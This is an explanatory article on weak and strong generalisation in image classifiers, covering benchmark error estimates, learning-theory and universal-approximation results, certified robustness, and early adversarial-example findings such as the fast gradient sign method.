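# Weak and strong generalisation: why image classifiers that pass standard benchmarks are fooled by tiny changes

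## What a test score measures, and what weak and strong generalisation mean

Generalisation in machine learning is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on examples outside its training data. Image classifiers are programs that give each picture a label such as "cat" or "7". Researchers usually measure their generalisation with a benchmark, a public collection of labelled images split into a training set and a test set. The best classifiers make very few errors on many of these tests, but they can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice, and their accuracy often drops on photographs from a new setting. Weak generalisation means doing well on new images of the same kind as the training images, while strong generalisation means staying correct on altered or unfamiliar ones.

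### From pixels to a score

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1994, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 255. There are 256^784 such lists, a number with 1,889 digits, and hardly any of them look like handwriting. Dividing each value by 255 puts it between 0 and 1, which makes the image a point in a 784-dimensional cube. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats images this way. A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns one number for each class, often a probability. The class with the highest number is the label it assigns.

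A neural network is a function of this sort with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how bad a prediction is, and training changes the weights to lower the average loss over the training set. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, which is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. For the test, researchers mostly use a cruder loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Its average over the test set is the error rate.

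The test images have to be separate because a model could score perfectly on its training set by memorising it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split between training and test images the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that current methods label about 99.87% of the test images correctly, which leaves about 13 errors.

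### Distribution, support and i.i.d. sampling

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the error rate on those 10,000 digits the empirical error. It matters because it estimates the expected error, which is the average error over the whole distribution the test images came from.

A distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome, such as one sixth for each face of a fair die. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce, which for the die is the numbers 1 to 6. A loaded die that shows a six once in a million rolls still has six in its support. With images, the distribution is over pairs of an image and its label. No one can write this distribution down, but parts of its support are easy to describe. MNIST's makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels inside the larger frame, so their procedure could not produce a seven with a white dot in each corner of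 the frame.

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) if each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Rolls of a single die are i.i.d. They would no longer be identically distributed if you switched to a differently weighted die halfway through, and they would no longer be independent if you copied down the previous result instead of rolling.

The makers of MNIST had to work to meet this condition. According to *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), the digits came from the American standards agency NIST, whose first release had a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a much harder test set written by 500 high school students. The makers of MNIST wanted training and test sets with similar distributions, so they mixed the two groups and split the result again. The two sets therefore match by design, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning*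 (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that whoever constructs a benchmark task can guarantee that the problem is i.i.d. Even so, MNIST fits the theory only loosely, because 48 employees wrote 4,999 of its 10,000 test digits, and digits written by the same person are not strictly independent.

### What 100 errors in 10,000 amount to

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 10,000 test images wrong. Its error rate is 1%, and the usual 95% interval around an error rate is

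error rate ± 2 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / number of images).

Here the root is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.001, so the interval is 1% plus or minus 0.2 percentage points, or 100 errors plus or minus 20. If many researchers each drew a fresh test set of this size and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected error. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many images.

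Yadav and Bottou, who work through this same case, warn that the formula relies on an approximation that breaks down at the extremes. For zero errors it gives an interval of zero width, although a classifier with an expected error of 0.03% would classify all 10,000 images correctly about one time in twenty. They also warn that the formula holds only for a single use of the test set, and researchers had used MNIST's test set for twenty-five years.

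This reuse makes test scores look slightly too good, but the effect is far too small to explain why a classifier fails on an image indistinguishable from one it got right. Yadav and Bottou measured the effect on MNIST, whose makers had prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000. They reconstructed the missing 50,000 from the NIST originals and tested older and newer classifiers on them. Error rates were generally a little higher on the recovered digits than on the official test set (1.08% against 0.82% for one small network), and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

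A larger limit is that the interval covers only the average error over one distribution, which doesn't show how the classifier will do on any particular input. Suppose sevens with a dash through the stem make up 1% of all digits. A classifier that fails on all of them and on nothing else has an expected error of 1%, the same as a classifier that misreads 1% of digits at random. But for a person who writes sevens that way, the first classifier misreads every seven, while the second misreads about one in a hundred. Rarer inputs usually don't affect the score at all. If some type of image has a probability of one in a million, a test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing even one example.

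The interval also doesn't carry over to another distribution, however large the test set is. If the NIST digits written by students and clerks had been kept separate, an error rate measured on the clerks' digits would have been an estimate for clerks only. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat the step from one benchmark to other data as a separate inference, which needs its own evidence that performance holds up across related problems and distributions.

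### Weak and strong generalisation

The terms weak and strong generalisation, as used here, come from *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018). The paper starts from the standard setting of learning theory, in which a finite i.i.d. sample is drawn from a fixed, unknown distribution over inputs, and a fixed, unknown relation links inputs to outputs. The distribution need not cover every possible input. Weak generalisation is good performance, under these assumptions, on unseen data from the same distribution. Kilbertus et al. regard it as a form of interpolation, because a growing sample eventually covers the distribution's whole support, and a new example then falls among old ones.

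Strong generalisation is success on inputs outside the support. Kilbertus and colleagues tie it to a belief they think many practitioners hold without stating, that a good model has approximately identified the true relation rather than only imitating it where there are data. If that were so, the model could be right where it had no examples. They use a causal argument to examine whether this belief is justified for images.

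Neither definition is meant to be mathematically precise. Kilbertus and colleagues call weak generalisation an "informal term" and introduce strong generalisation with "one could call this". Schölkopf and colleagues later list "strong", "horizontal" and "out-of-distribution" as names for generalisation from one problem to the next. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues use the similar phrase "weak-to-strong generalisation" for a different idea, the finding that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model.

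Read literally, the 2018 definition of strong generalisation excludes inputs that lie inside the support but are so improbable that no training set will ever include them. Failures on these inputs are no less puzzling to the user than failures outside the support. It therefore makes sense to count correct behaviour on them as strong generalisation too, provided the two cases are kept distinct.

### Impossible inputs and improbable ones

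*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) separates test distributions that only reweight the training distribution from those that reach outside its support. The two cases differ in what can be guaranteed about a classifier's error. Suppose night photographs make up 1% of a street-scene classifier's training distribution but 50% of the images it receives in use. Each night photograph is then 50 times as common as in training, and no image has increased by a larger factor, so the expected error in use is at most 50 times the expected error on the training distribution. The error reaches this bound if the classifier had a 1% expected error on the training distribution and all its mistakes fell on night photographs, because it then gets every night photograph wrong and has a 50% error in use.

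That is a terrible result, but the error is bounded, and a larger training sample would help because it would contain more night photographs. If the training distribution has no night photographs, the ratio is infinite and the bound disappears. Performance can then be "arbitrarily poor", as Netanyahu and colleagues put it, unless some further knowledge about the problem makes up for the missing photographs.

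*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this for a learner that must find the true labelling rule among a finite number of candidates. If every input has some chance of appearing in training, a large enough sample makes the error as low as desired with high probability, and the same sample size works whichever candidate is true and whatever distribution the test uses. This guarantee can fail if the training distribution omits some inputs, even if it covers infinitely many others.

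An example with three candidate rules and two labels shows why. At least two of the three rules must agree on any input, so over infinitely many inputs some pair of rules agrees infinitely often. If the training distribution produces only inputs on which that pair agrees, both rules generate the same training data, and every learning method returns the same classifier for both. Wherever the two rules differ, that classifier is wrong for one of them, and more data from the same distribution cannot help. The theorem concerns the worst case, and real image distributions need not be this difficult, but it rules out any general guarantee based on sample size alone.

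A small change to the training data can make an impossible input merely improbable. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) reports a small experiment with networks whose training inputs were only ever 0 or 1. The networks predicted well at those two points, but in between their predictions varied from one training run to the next. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made the predictions in between much more regular. Gaussian noise gives every number some probability, so it moved the midpoint 0.5 into the support, even though 0.5 is five standard deviations from either input and would almost never appear in a sample.

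### How small is a small change?

Placing altered images on this map requires a measure of how large each alteration is. The two standard measures are the l2 norm and the l-infinity norm. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If one pixel value changes by 3, another changes by 4 and the rest stay the same, the l2 norm is 5 and the l-infinity norm is 4.

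The l-infinity and l2 limits allow quite different changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to such changes, sets the limits for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The l-infinity limit allows all of them to shift by 8 brightness steps at once, which gives an l2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the l2 limit. The l2 limit allows a single value to move by half its range.

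Small changes to an image do not by themselves make a classifier fail. Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed digits typically differ from the originals by one brightness step in about 76 of the 784 pixels, and their small network had almost the same error rate on both versions of the test set, 0.81% and 0.82%. The failures come from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered slightly to make a model mislabel them.

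Such images can fall on either side of the border. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, note that certain background pixels never vary in EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, so changing them produces an image with probability zero. They measured ordinary adversarial alterations and found that they lead almost straight out of the set of realistic images. But they also constructed adversarial examples that stay within the set, for instance by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. They knew the set exactly for their synthetic letters but had to approximate it for EMNIST, so the EMNIST evidence is less direct.

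Changes of domain, such as a new camera, country or style of picture, more often produce images outside the support of the training distribution. Netanyahu and colleagues give the example of a robot that must grasp objects of a size absent from its training data. But a student's handwritten 4 may look just like some clerk's 4, in which case moving from clerks to students partly changes how often familiar shapes appear.

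Both sorts of change raise the question of how a classifier can correctly label 99 out of 100 fresh images from its benchmark, yet mislabel a copy of one of them that looks the same to a person, or an ordinary photograph from somewhere new.

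## Up to 2012: the theorems behind the belief that anything can be learned

By the early 1990s, mathematicians had proved two results that seemed to make it unlikely that a tiny change to an image could fool a trained classifier. One gives conditions under which learning from examples succeeds, and the other shows how much a neural network can represent. Together they encouraged the view that a large enough network with enough data can learn anything. Both results are correct, but neither rules out such failures.

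### Choosing the model with the lowest training error

Empirical risk minimisation is the rule of choosing, from some class of models, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples. Write R(f) for a model's expected loss over the whole distribution and Rₙ(f) for its average loss on n training examples. The rule is consistent if the chosen model fₙ approaches the best model in the class as n grows:

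R(fₙ) → the lowest R(f) in the class, and Rₙ(fₙ) → the same value.

The arrows mean that the chance of differing from the limit by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. Kilbertus and colleagues use consistency as the formal counterpart of weak generalisation.

Consistency requires that the examples be i.i.d. from a fixed distribution and that the class of functions be limited. If the class contained every possible function, the rule could choose one that memorises the training digits and answers "seven" for everything else, which would get about 90% of new digits wrong.

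A finite class avoids this problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a single model's training error on n examples differs from its expected error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For N models, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most N times this bound. With a million models and 10,000 examples, there is a 95% chance that all the training errors lie within 3 percentage points of the expected errors. The expected error of the model with the lowest training error is then at most 6 points above that of the best model, because the first model's training error can be 3 points too low and the best model's 3 points too high. Both figures shrink towards zero as the number of examples grows.

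A network with a million 32-bit weights also belongs to a finite class, which has 2^32,000,000 members. For this class, the same formula requires about 110 billion examples to bring every network's training error within one percentage point of its expected error. Networks do well with far fewer examples, so the bound is very loose.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis extended the argument to infinite classes of models. They measured a class's richness by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points to which its models can assign every combination of two labels. For straight lines in a plane, it is three. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) cites the resulting theorem that a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to generalise.

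### Universal approximation

The second result concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute

g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

Each of the N units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. A common choice in the 1980s was a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The universal approximation theorem states that for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and every ε > 0, there are a number of units and a set of weights for which

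|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, trace early versions of the universal approximation theorem to two 1989 papers. Cybenko proved it for sigmoid-type activations and continuous functions on a cube, while Hornik, Stinchcombe and White showed that one hidden layer is enough for a much wider class of functions. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove a later version that covers practically every activation function in use. The main exception is polynomial activations. If the activation is a polynomial of degree 3, the output of a network with one hidden layer has degree at most 3, however many units the layer has.

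When such a network has a single input, multiplying the input of a sigmoid by a large number turns its curve into a near-vertical step. Adding steps of different heights gives a staircase, and with enough small steps, the staircase closely follows any continuous curve. If the curve's slope never exceeds 1, about 50 steps keep the staircase within 0.01 of the curve on the interval from 0 to 1.

Labels are harder to approximate than continuous curves because they jump at the border between two classes, and no continuous function can stay within a small ε of the labels on both sides of a jump. Petersen and Zech therefore also give a version for functions with jumps, in which the network's average error can be made small but its largest error may stay large.

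### Enough data and a large enough network

The two results fit together neatly. Let R* be the lowest expected loss that any function could achieve, and let R_F be the lowest in the chosen class of networks. The learned network's excess loss then has two parts:

R(fₙ) − R* = [R(fₙ) − R_F] + [R_F − R*].

Consistency means that more data shrinks the first part of the error, and universal approximation means that a larger network can shrink the second. A larger network also needs more data, because it belongs to a richer class of functions, but both parts vanish if the network grows slowly enough as data is added. Kilbertus and colleagues describe the resulting conventional wisdom as "with enough data and powerful models anything can be learned".

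This slogan leaves open how many examples are "enough". Xu and Mannor point out that if the class contains all measurable functions, which in practice means all functions, no algorithm converges at a rate that holds for every distribution. Whatever number of examples we fix in advance, some distribution requires more. Since nobody knows the distribution of natural images, we can't use the theorems to work out how many photographs to collect.

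### Imitating a mechanism and identifying it

A model can also reach a low expected loss by imitating a relation without identifying it, and empirical risk minimisation aims only at imitation. Kilbertus and colleagues take this distinction between imitation and identification from Vapnik and base their idea of strong generalisation on it.

Under squared loss, the excess loss of a model f over the best possible predictor f* equals the average of (f(x) − f*(x))² over the data distribution. A model with a small excess loss therefore matches f* only on average, and only where data fall.

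Identification means recovering f* itself. Kilbertus and colleagues note that this is typically an ill-posed inverse problem, for which only asymptotic results exist, meaning results about the limit of unlimited data. When such a problem is unstable, a tiny error in the data can cause a huge error in the answer. Computing a car's speed from its recorded position is an example. If the record deviates from the true position by 0.001 × sin(1,000,000t) metres, where t is the time in seconds, it imitates the position to within a millimetre, but the speed computed from it is wrong by up to 1,000 metres per second.

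### Three gaps between the theorems and a reliable classifier

The approximation theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that training will find it. As an extreme case, Petersen and Zech construct an activation function whose graph runs through every polynomial with rational coefficients, one interval after another. A single unit with this activation can come as close as desired to any continuous function on an interval, because some value of its constant b picks out a suitable polynomial. They remark that no practical algorithm could efficiently find the right weights. Ordinary networks are far easier to train, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find good weights for them either. The learning theorem has a similar weakness, because it assumes that someone has already found the network with the lowest training loss. If many networks tie, it doesn't determine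 which one training will pick.

Another gap lies between average and worst-case performance. Consistency concerns the expected loss, which is an average, and newer learning theorems often do too. For networks whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate, Petersen and Zech bound the difference between training loss and expected loss, even when there are far more weights than training examples. For very large networks, the main part of the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so halving that part would take 2^786 times as many examples.

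Finally, the learning theorem assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and the approximation theorem covers a single region and allows any behaviour outside it. A classifier can therefore be perfect on its own distribution and still fail on inputs just outside it. Suppose each input has two coordinates, a and b, and the true label is the sign of a. In every training and test example b is 0, like a background pixel that never varies. A classifier that outputs the sign of 0.01a + b then makes no mistakes. But at the point (1, 0), lowering b by 0.011 makes the sum negative and flips the answer, although the true label stays positive. When a is closer to 0, an even smaller change is enough. Petersen and Zech use a similar example to show that a classifier can be optimal on its distribution's support and have adversarial examples just outside. They also show that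 if the support covers every meaningful input, an optimal classifier has no adversarial examples.

### Why the kind of closeness matters

The approximation theorem for continuous functions bounds the error at every point of a region, which is much stronger than bounding the average error. A bound at every point protects against small perturbations.

Take a classification task with two labels, and suppose the sign of a scoring function s gives the correct label. Suppose also that s has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the input a distance r changes the score by at most L × r. Let x be an image with margin γ, so that its score is at least γ away from zero, and say the score is positive. Now let g be a network that stays within γ/2 of s everywhere in a region containing x and its altered copies. If a perturbation v is shorter than γ/(2L), then

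s(x + v) ≥ γ − L × (length of v) > γ − γ/2 = γ/2,

g(x + v) ≥ s(x + v) − γ/2 > 0.

The network therefore keeps the right sign, and the same argument works for a negative score. If s has a margin of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, for example, no perturbation shorter than 0.25 can fool the network. The network itself can be arbitrarily steep, as long as its output differs from s by less than half the margin. Petersen and Zech prove a related result for a trained network that itself has Lipschitz constant L, where the safe distance is γ/L.

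Suppose every image in class A is at least a distance D from every image in class B. Then a suitable scoring function is s(x) = (d(x, B) − d(x, A))/2, where d(x, A) and d(x, B) are the distances from x to the nearest image in each class. This function has Lipschitz constant 1 and a margin of at least D/2 on every image in either class. Any network whose output stays within D/4 of s(x) therefore resists all perturbations shorter than D/4. The universal approximation theorem of 1989 guarantees that such a network exists, so it already implied that robust classifiers are possible for any two well-separated classes.

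A network that is close to the correct function only on average has no such protection. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and the correct score is 1 for all of them. A network outputs 1 except on 1,000 narrow strips, where it outputs −1. Each strip is 0.000001 wide, and their centres are 0.001 apart, starting at 0.0005. The strips cover 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 of the interval, so the error rate is 0.1%, and the network would get about ten examples wrong in a test set of 10,000. But every point in the interval is within 0.0005 of a strip, so changing an input by at most 0.0005 can fool the network anywhere in the interval.

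A lower error rate does not by itself mean that errors are farther away. If the strips have width w and spacing q, the error rate is w/q and the greatest distance to an error is about q/2. Setting w = q² makes the error rate equal to q, so the error rate and the distance can shrink towards zero together. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that networks can behave like this, since a function with 1,000 narrow dips is still continuous. The strips are contrived, but in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, rare errors can lie close to most points without them.

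### Networks that come with a proof

A robust network is of limited use if nobody can check that it is robust. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Since 2019, researchers have used theorems to examine whether this gap reflects a limit on what provably robust networks can represent.

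Interval bound propagation is a simple method for proving that a network is robust. It replaces each pixel value with an interval, such as 0.47 to 0.53, and then calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no perturbation within those intervals can change the label. The method is fast but ignores how values depend on one another. For x − x, with x anywhere between 0 and 1, it gives the interval from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. The method can therefore fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

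Whether the proof succeeds depends on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. Baader and colleagues show two networks that compute the same function, with outputs between 0 and 1. Interval bound propagation gives the correct range for one and 0 to 1.5 for the other. They then prove that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, there is a network whose computed interval matches the function's true range to within the tolerance for every box of inputs. When the box is a single point, this is the ordinary universal approximation theorem.

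Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended this from one activation function to nearly all those in common use. From this they concluded that if a continuous scoring function keeps its label within a given distance of each image in a set, and never lands exactly on the boundary there, then some neural network classifier gives those images the same labels, and interval bound propagation proves that network robust at the same distance. Much as in the margin argument above, they choose a network whose error is smaller than the function's smallest distance from the boundary.

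Neither theorem gives a practical way to find the network. Both constructions cover the input space with a fine grid and build the function from small bumps on its blocks. If each pixel's range of values were divided into ten, the grid for an MNIST digit would have 10^784 cells. Baader and colleagues say that they offer no training method, and that if a search for such a network fails, either the network was too small or the optimisation was unsuccessful.

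Wang and colleagues showed that a cleverer construction would not remove the difficulty in general. They encode a logical formula as a network with outputs between 0 and 1. The network's highest output is well above 1/2 if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and well below 1/2 otherwise. If there were an efficient way to turn any network into one with accurate intervals, a single interval calculation over all inputs would reveal whether the formula has a solution. Deciding this is an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. But the argument concerns the hardest networks and a box containing every possible input. Certifying an image classifier takes only small boxes around particular images, so the result does not show that certification is infeasible for the networks people actually train.

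The proof method has limits of its own. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider points on a line with alternating labels, two units apart, so that a perfect classifier could protect each point up to a distance of 1. They prove that even with three such points, no single standard ReLU network allows interval proofs for every distance below 1. This is compatible with the existence theorems, because for any fixed distance below 1, such as 0.99, some network works. Networks with only one hidden layer are more limited. At a protected distance of 0.5, none of them allows interval proofs for nine such points. Some one-hidden-layer networks are robust on these points, so the obstacle is the method of proof. Mirman and colleagues see their results as an explanation for the accuracy gap in practice. That is less convincing for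 deep networks, where their theorem concerns only the limiting case in which the protected intervals touch.

Computers also round numbers, which the earlier theorems don't take into account. Hwang and colleagues found that rounding breaks one of Baader and colleagues' building blocks, a small network that should return the smaller of two numbers but returns 0 when given 1 and a sufficiently tiny positive number. They nevertheless proved a stronger theorem for rounded arithmetic. For any robust classifier on such inputs, some network makes identical predictions on the chosen images, and interval bound propagation can prove that network robust. An exact match is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs. So if an accurate and robust classifier exists for CIFAR-10, a lack of expressive power cannot explain the gap there. Other possible explanations include the training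 method, the amount of data and the size of the network.

### A theorem that equates generalisation with "weak robustness"

In a 2010 paper, Xu and Mannor proved that a learning algorithm generalises if and only if it is weakly robust. An algorithm generalises in this sense if its expected loss exceeds its training loss by at most an amount that vanishes as the training set grows. The theorem could easily give the impression that good generalisation brings resistance to perturbations.

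Their definition of weak robustness compares whole test sets. An algorithm is weakly robust if, for each size n, there is a collection of possible test sets with two properties. As n grows, the probability that a random test set belongs to the collection approaches 1, and the amount by which the average loss on the worst test set in the collection exceeds the training loss approaches 0.

An algorithm that returns the network with the 1,000 strips, whatever the training data, meets this definition. With enough examples, its training error and its error on nearly every random test set are both close to 0.1%, so it generalises and is weakly robust. An attacker could raise the error to 100% by moving 10,000 test points into the nearest strips. But the chance of randomly drawing 10,000 points that all lie in strips is 0.001^10,000, or 10^−30,000, so the collection can leave such test sets out.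 Weak robustness covers only the variation that random sampling produces, so it doesn't rule out errors on points an attacker has chosen.

Xu and Mannor also define a stronger form of robustness, closer to the everyday meaning. All possible examples must be divisible into K cells, fixed before training, so that any example in the same cell as a training example has nearly the same loss. They prove that an algorithm with this property generalises, and that the gap between its training and expected loss shrinks roughly like √(K/n) for n training examples. This bound is of little practical use for images, because splitting each MNIST pixel into just "dark" and "light" already gives 2^784 cells.

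Even this stronger property does not rule out adversarial examples, because a small perturbation can move an input from one cell into the next. Xu and Mannor give the example of a method that divides the inputs into cells and gives each cell the majority label of its training examples. The method satisfies their definition perfectly, since all examples with the same label in the same cell have the same loss. But if the cells are tenths of the interval from 0 to 1, and the two that meet at 0.3 have different labels, moving an input from 0.2999 to 0.3001 changes the method's answer even if the true label stays the same.

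## 2013 to 2018: tiny perturbations are found and most early defences fail

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, there was a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, stated the assumption this contradicted, which low test error had encouraged. The assumption was that a good network should give a high probability to the correct class for every image within some small radius of a training image. This seems reasonable because a change too small to see does not turn a picture of a car into a picture of something else. The machine learning conference ICLR (2024) made the paper runner-up for its Test of Time Award, for helping to start research on such attacks and on defences against them.

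### Searching for the smallest change that works

The search starts from an image x and a wrong label l. It looks for the shortest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a substitute:

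c × |r| + loss(x + r, l).

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability, and the constant c sets the penalty for a larger change. The researchers tried different values of c to find a small change that still produced l. The minimisation uses the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Training also uses gradients, but to adjust the weights, whereas this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

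Distortion here means the square root of the average squared change per pixel. Two small MNIST networks, with test errors of 1.64% and 1.54%, labelled all their training images correctly. When the search altered those images, with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065, both networks' accuracy fell to 0%. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, these distortions are about 15 and 17 steps. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either distortion, caused no errors in these two networks. Noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of the images.

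The changes were much smaller for photographs. Szegedy and colleagues show altered photographs of different things that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" in every case. AlexNet is a 2012 network for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, which is less than two brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do for MNIST.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that such networks can still generalise well because adversarial examples might be extremely rare, yet lie close to nearly every image, like the rational numbers among the reals. They said that they did not understand the matter deeply.

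### Changes that fool more than one network

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether each network has its own flaws, caused by its random starting weights or its particular training images. They split the MNIST training set in half and trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. They then altered test images to fool each network and showed those images to the other two.

Images altered to fool a network trained on one half of the training data caused error rates of 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other half. Random noise of similar size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, about the same as the networks' ordinary test error. Enlarging the adversarial changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. Most of the original, smaller changes failed to transfer, perhaps because a change that barely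 crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's. But the enlarged changes transferred too often for the flaws to be accidents of one training set.

The problem also affected models simpler than deep networks. A linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class, had a test error of 7.4%, but a distortion of 0.062 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Penalising large weights very heavily raised the distortion needed to 0.14, but it also raised the test error to 20%.

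Szegedy and colleagues also calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight layers could stretch a change in its input. The limit is a factor of 2.75 for the first layer and between 3.12 and 11 for the others, and the eight limits multiply to about 790,000. A small product would have guaranteed that no nearby adversarial examples exist, by the margin argument for functions with a small Lipschitz constant. A product this large doesn't establish whether they exist, because a real change may not be stretched to the limit in every layer.

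### Many small effects that add up

Linear classifiers were also fooled by tiny perturbations, which suggested a simpler cause than the complexity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

In a linear model, the score for a class is w·x, a weighted sum of the pixel values. A perturbation η changes this score by w·η. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the largest increase comes from changing every value by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. For n pixel values with an average absolute weight of m, the score then rises by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if ε stays the same.

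Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. Suppose every weight has the same size m, and every pixel value changes by one brightness step, which is 1/255. The score then moves by

150,528 × m/255 ≈ 590m if the changes align with the weights, and

√150,528 × m/255 ≈ 1.5m for a typical random change.

The square root appears because random changes push the score up about as often as down, so most of their effects cancel. The aligned change moves the score √150,528, or about 388, times as far as the random one, although both alter each pixel value by the same tiny amount. Raising a single pixel value from its minimum to its maximum moves the score by m, so the aligned change has as much effect as 590 of these full-range changes.

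This also helps to explain why noise did so little harm on MNIST. The images have 28 by 28 pixels, so a distortion of 0.058 has a Euclidean length of 28 × 0.058, or about 1.6, while noise of 0.1 has a length of about 2.8. The noise is longer, but it is spread over all 784 directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one direction chosen beforehand. If a flat boundary lies 1.6 away, the noise would have to move the image 16 standard deviations towards the boundary to cross it.

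Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turned this comparison into a theorem. For a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change to alter the label. They proved a similar result for curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough, and it closely matched measurements on deep networks. An attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one.

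This arithmetic, however, compares an attack with noise rather than with the distance between the classes. Suppose two classes differ by 0.5 in every pixel value, always in the direction of the weights. An image's score is then 0.25 × mn from the boundary, and an attacker must change each value by 0.25, however many pixels there are. High dimension makes a linear classifier fragile only if its score depends on differences that are small in each pixel. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes such a task, where the averages of the two classes are 0.2 apart in Euclidean distance. Every linear classifier that makes no errors on this task can be fooled by changes with an average length of 0.1 or less. With 2,500 inputs, the best one withstands random noise at least 15 times as long as the changes that fool it. Explaining the failures on photographs also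 requires knowing why trained networks rely on such small differences when larger ones are available.

### One step along the gradient

If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can skip the long search. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues calculates the gradient of the loss once and shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

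Here J is the loss, θ is the weights, y is the correct label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the same l-infinity limit increases the loss more. For a deep network the formula is an approximation, and its success is evidence that the network is nearly linear.

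On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the method made a linear classifier get 99.9% of images wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, got 89.4% wrong and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. The changes are easy to see, since 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a similar maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph.

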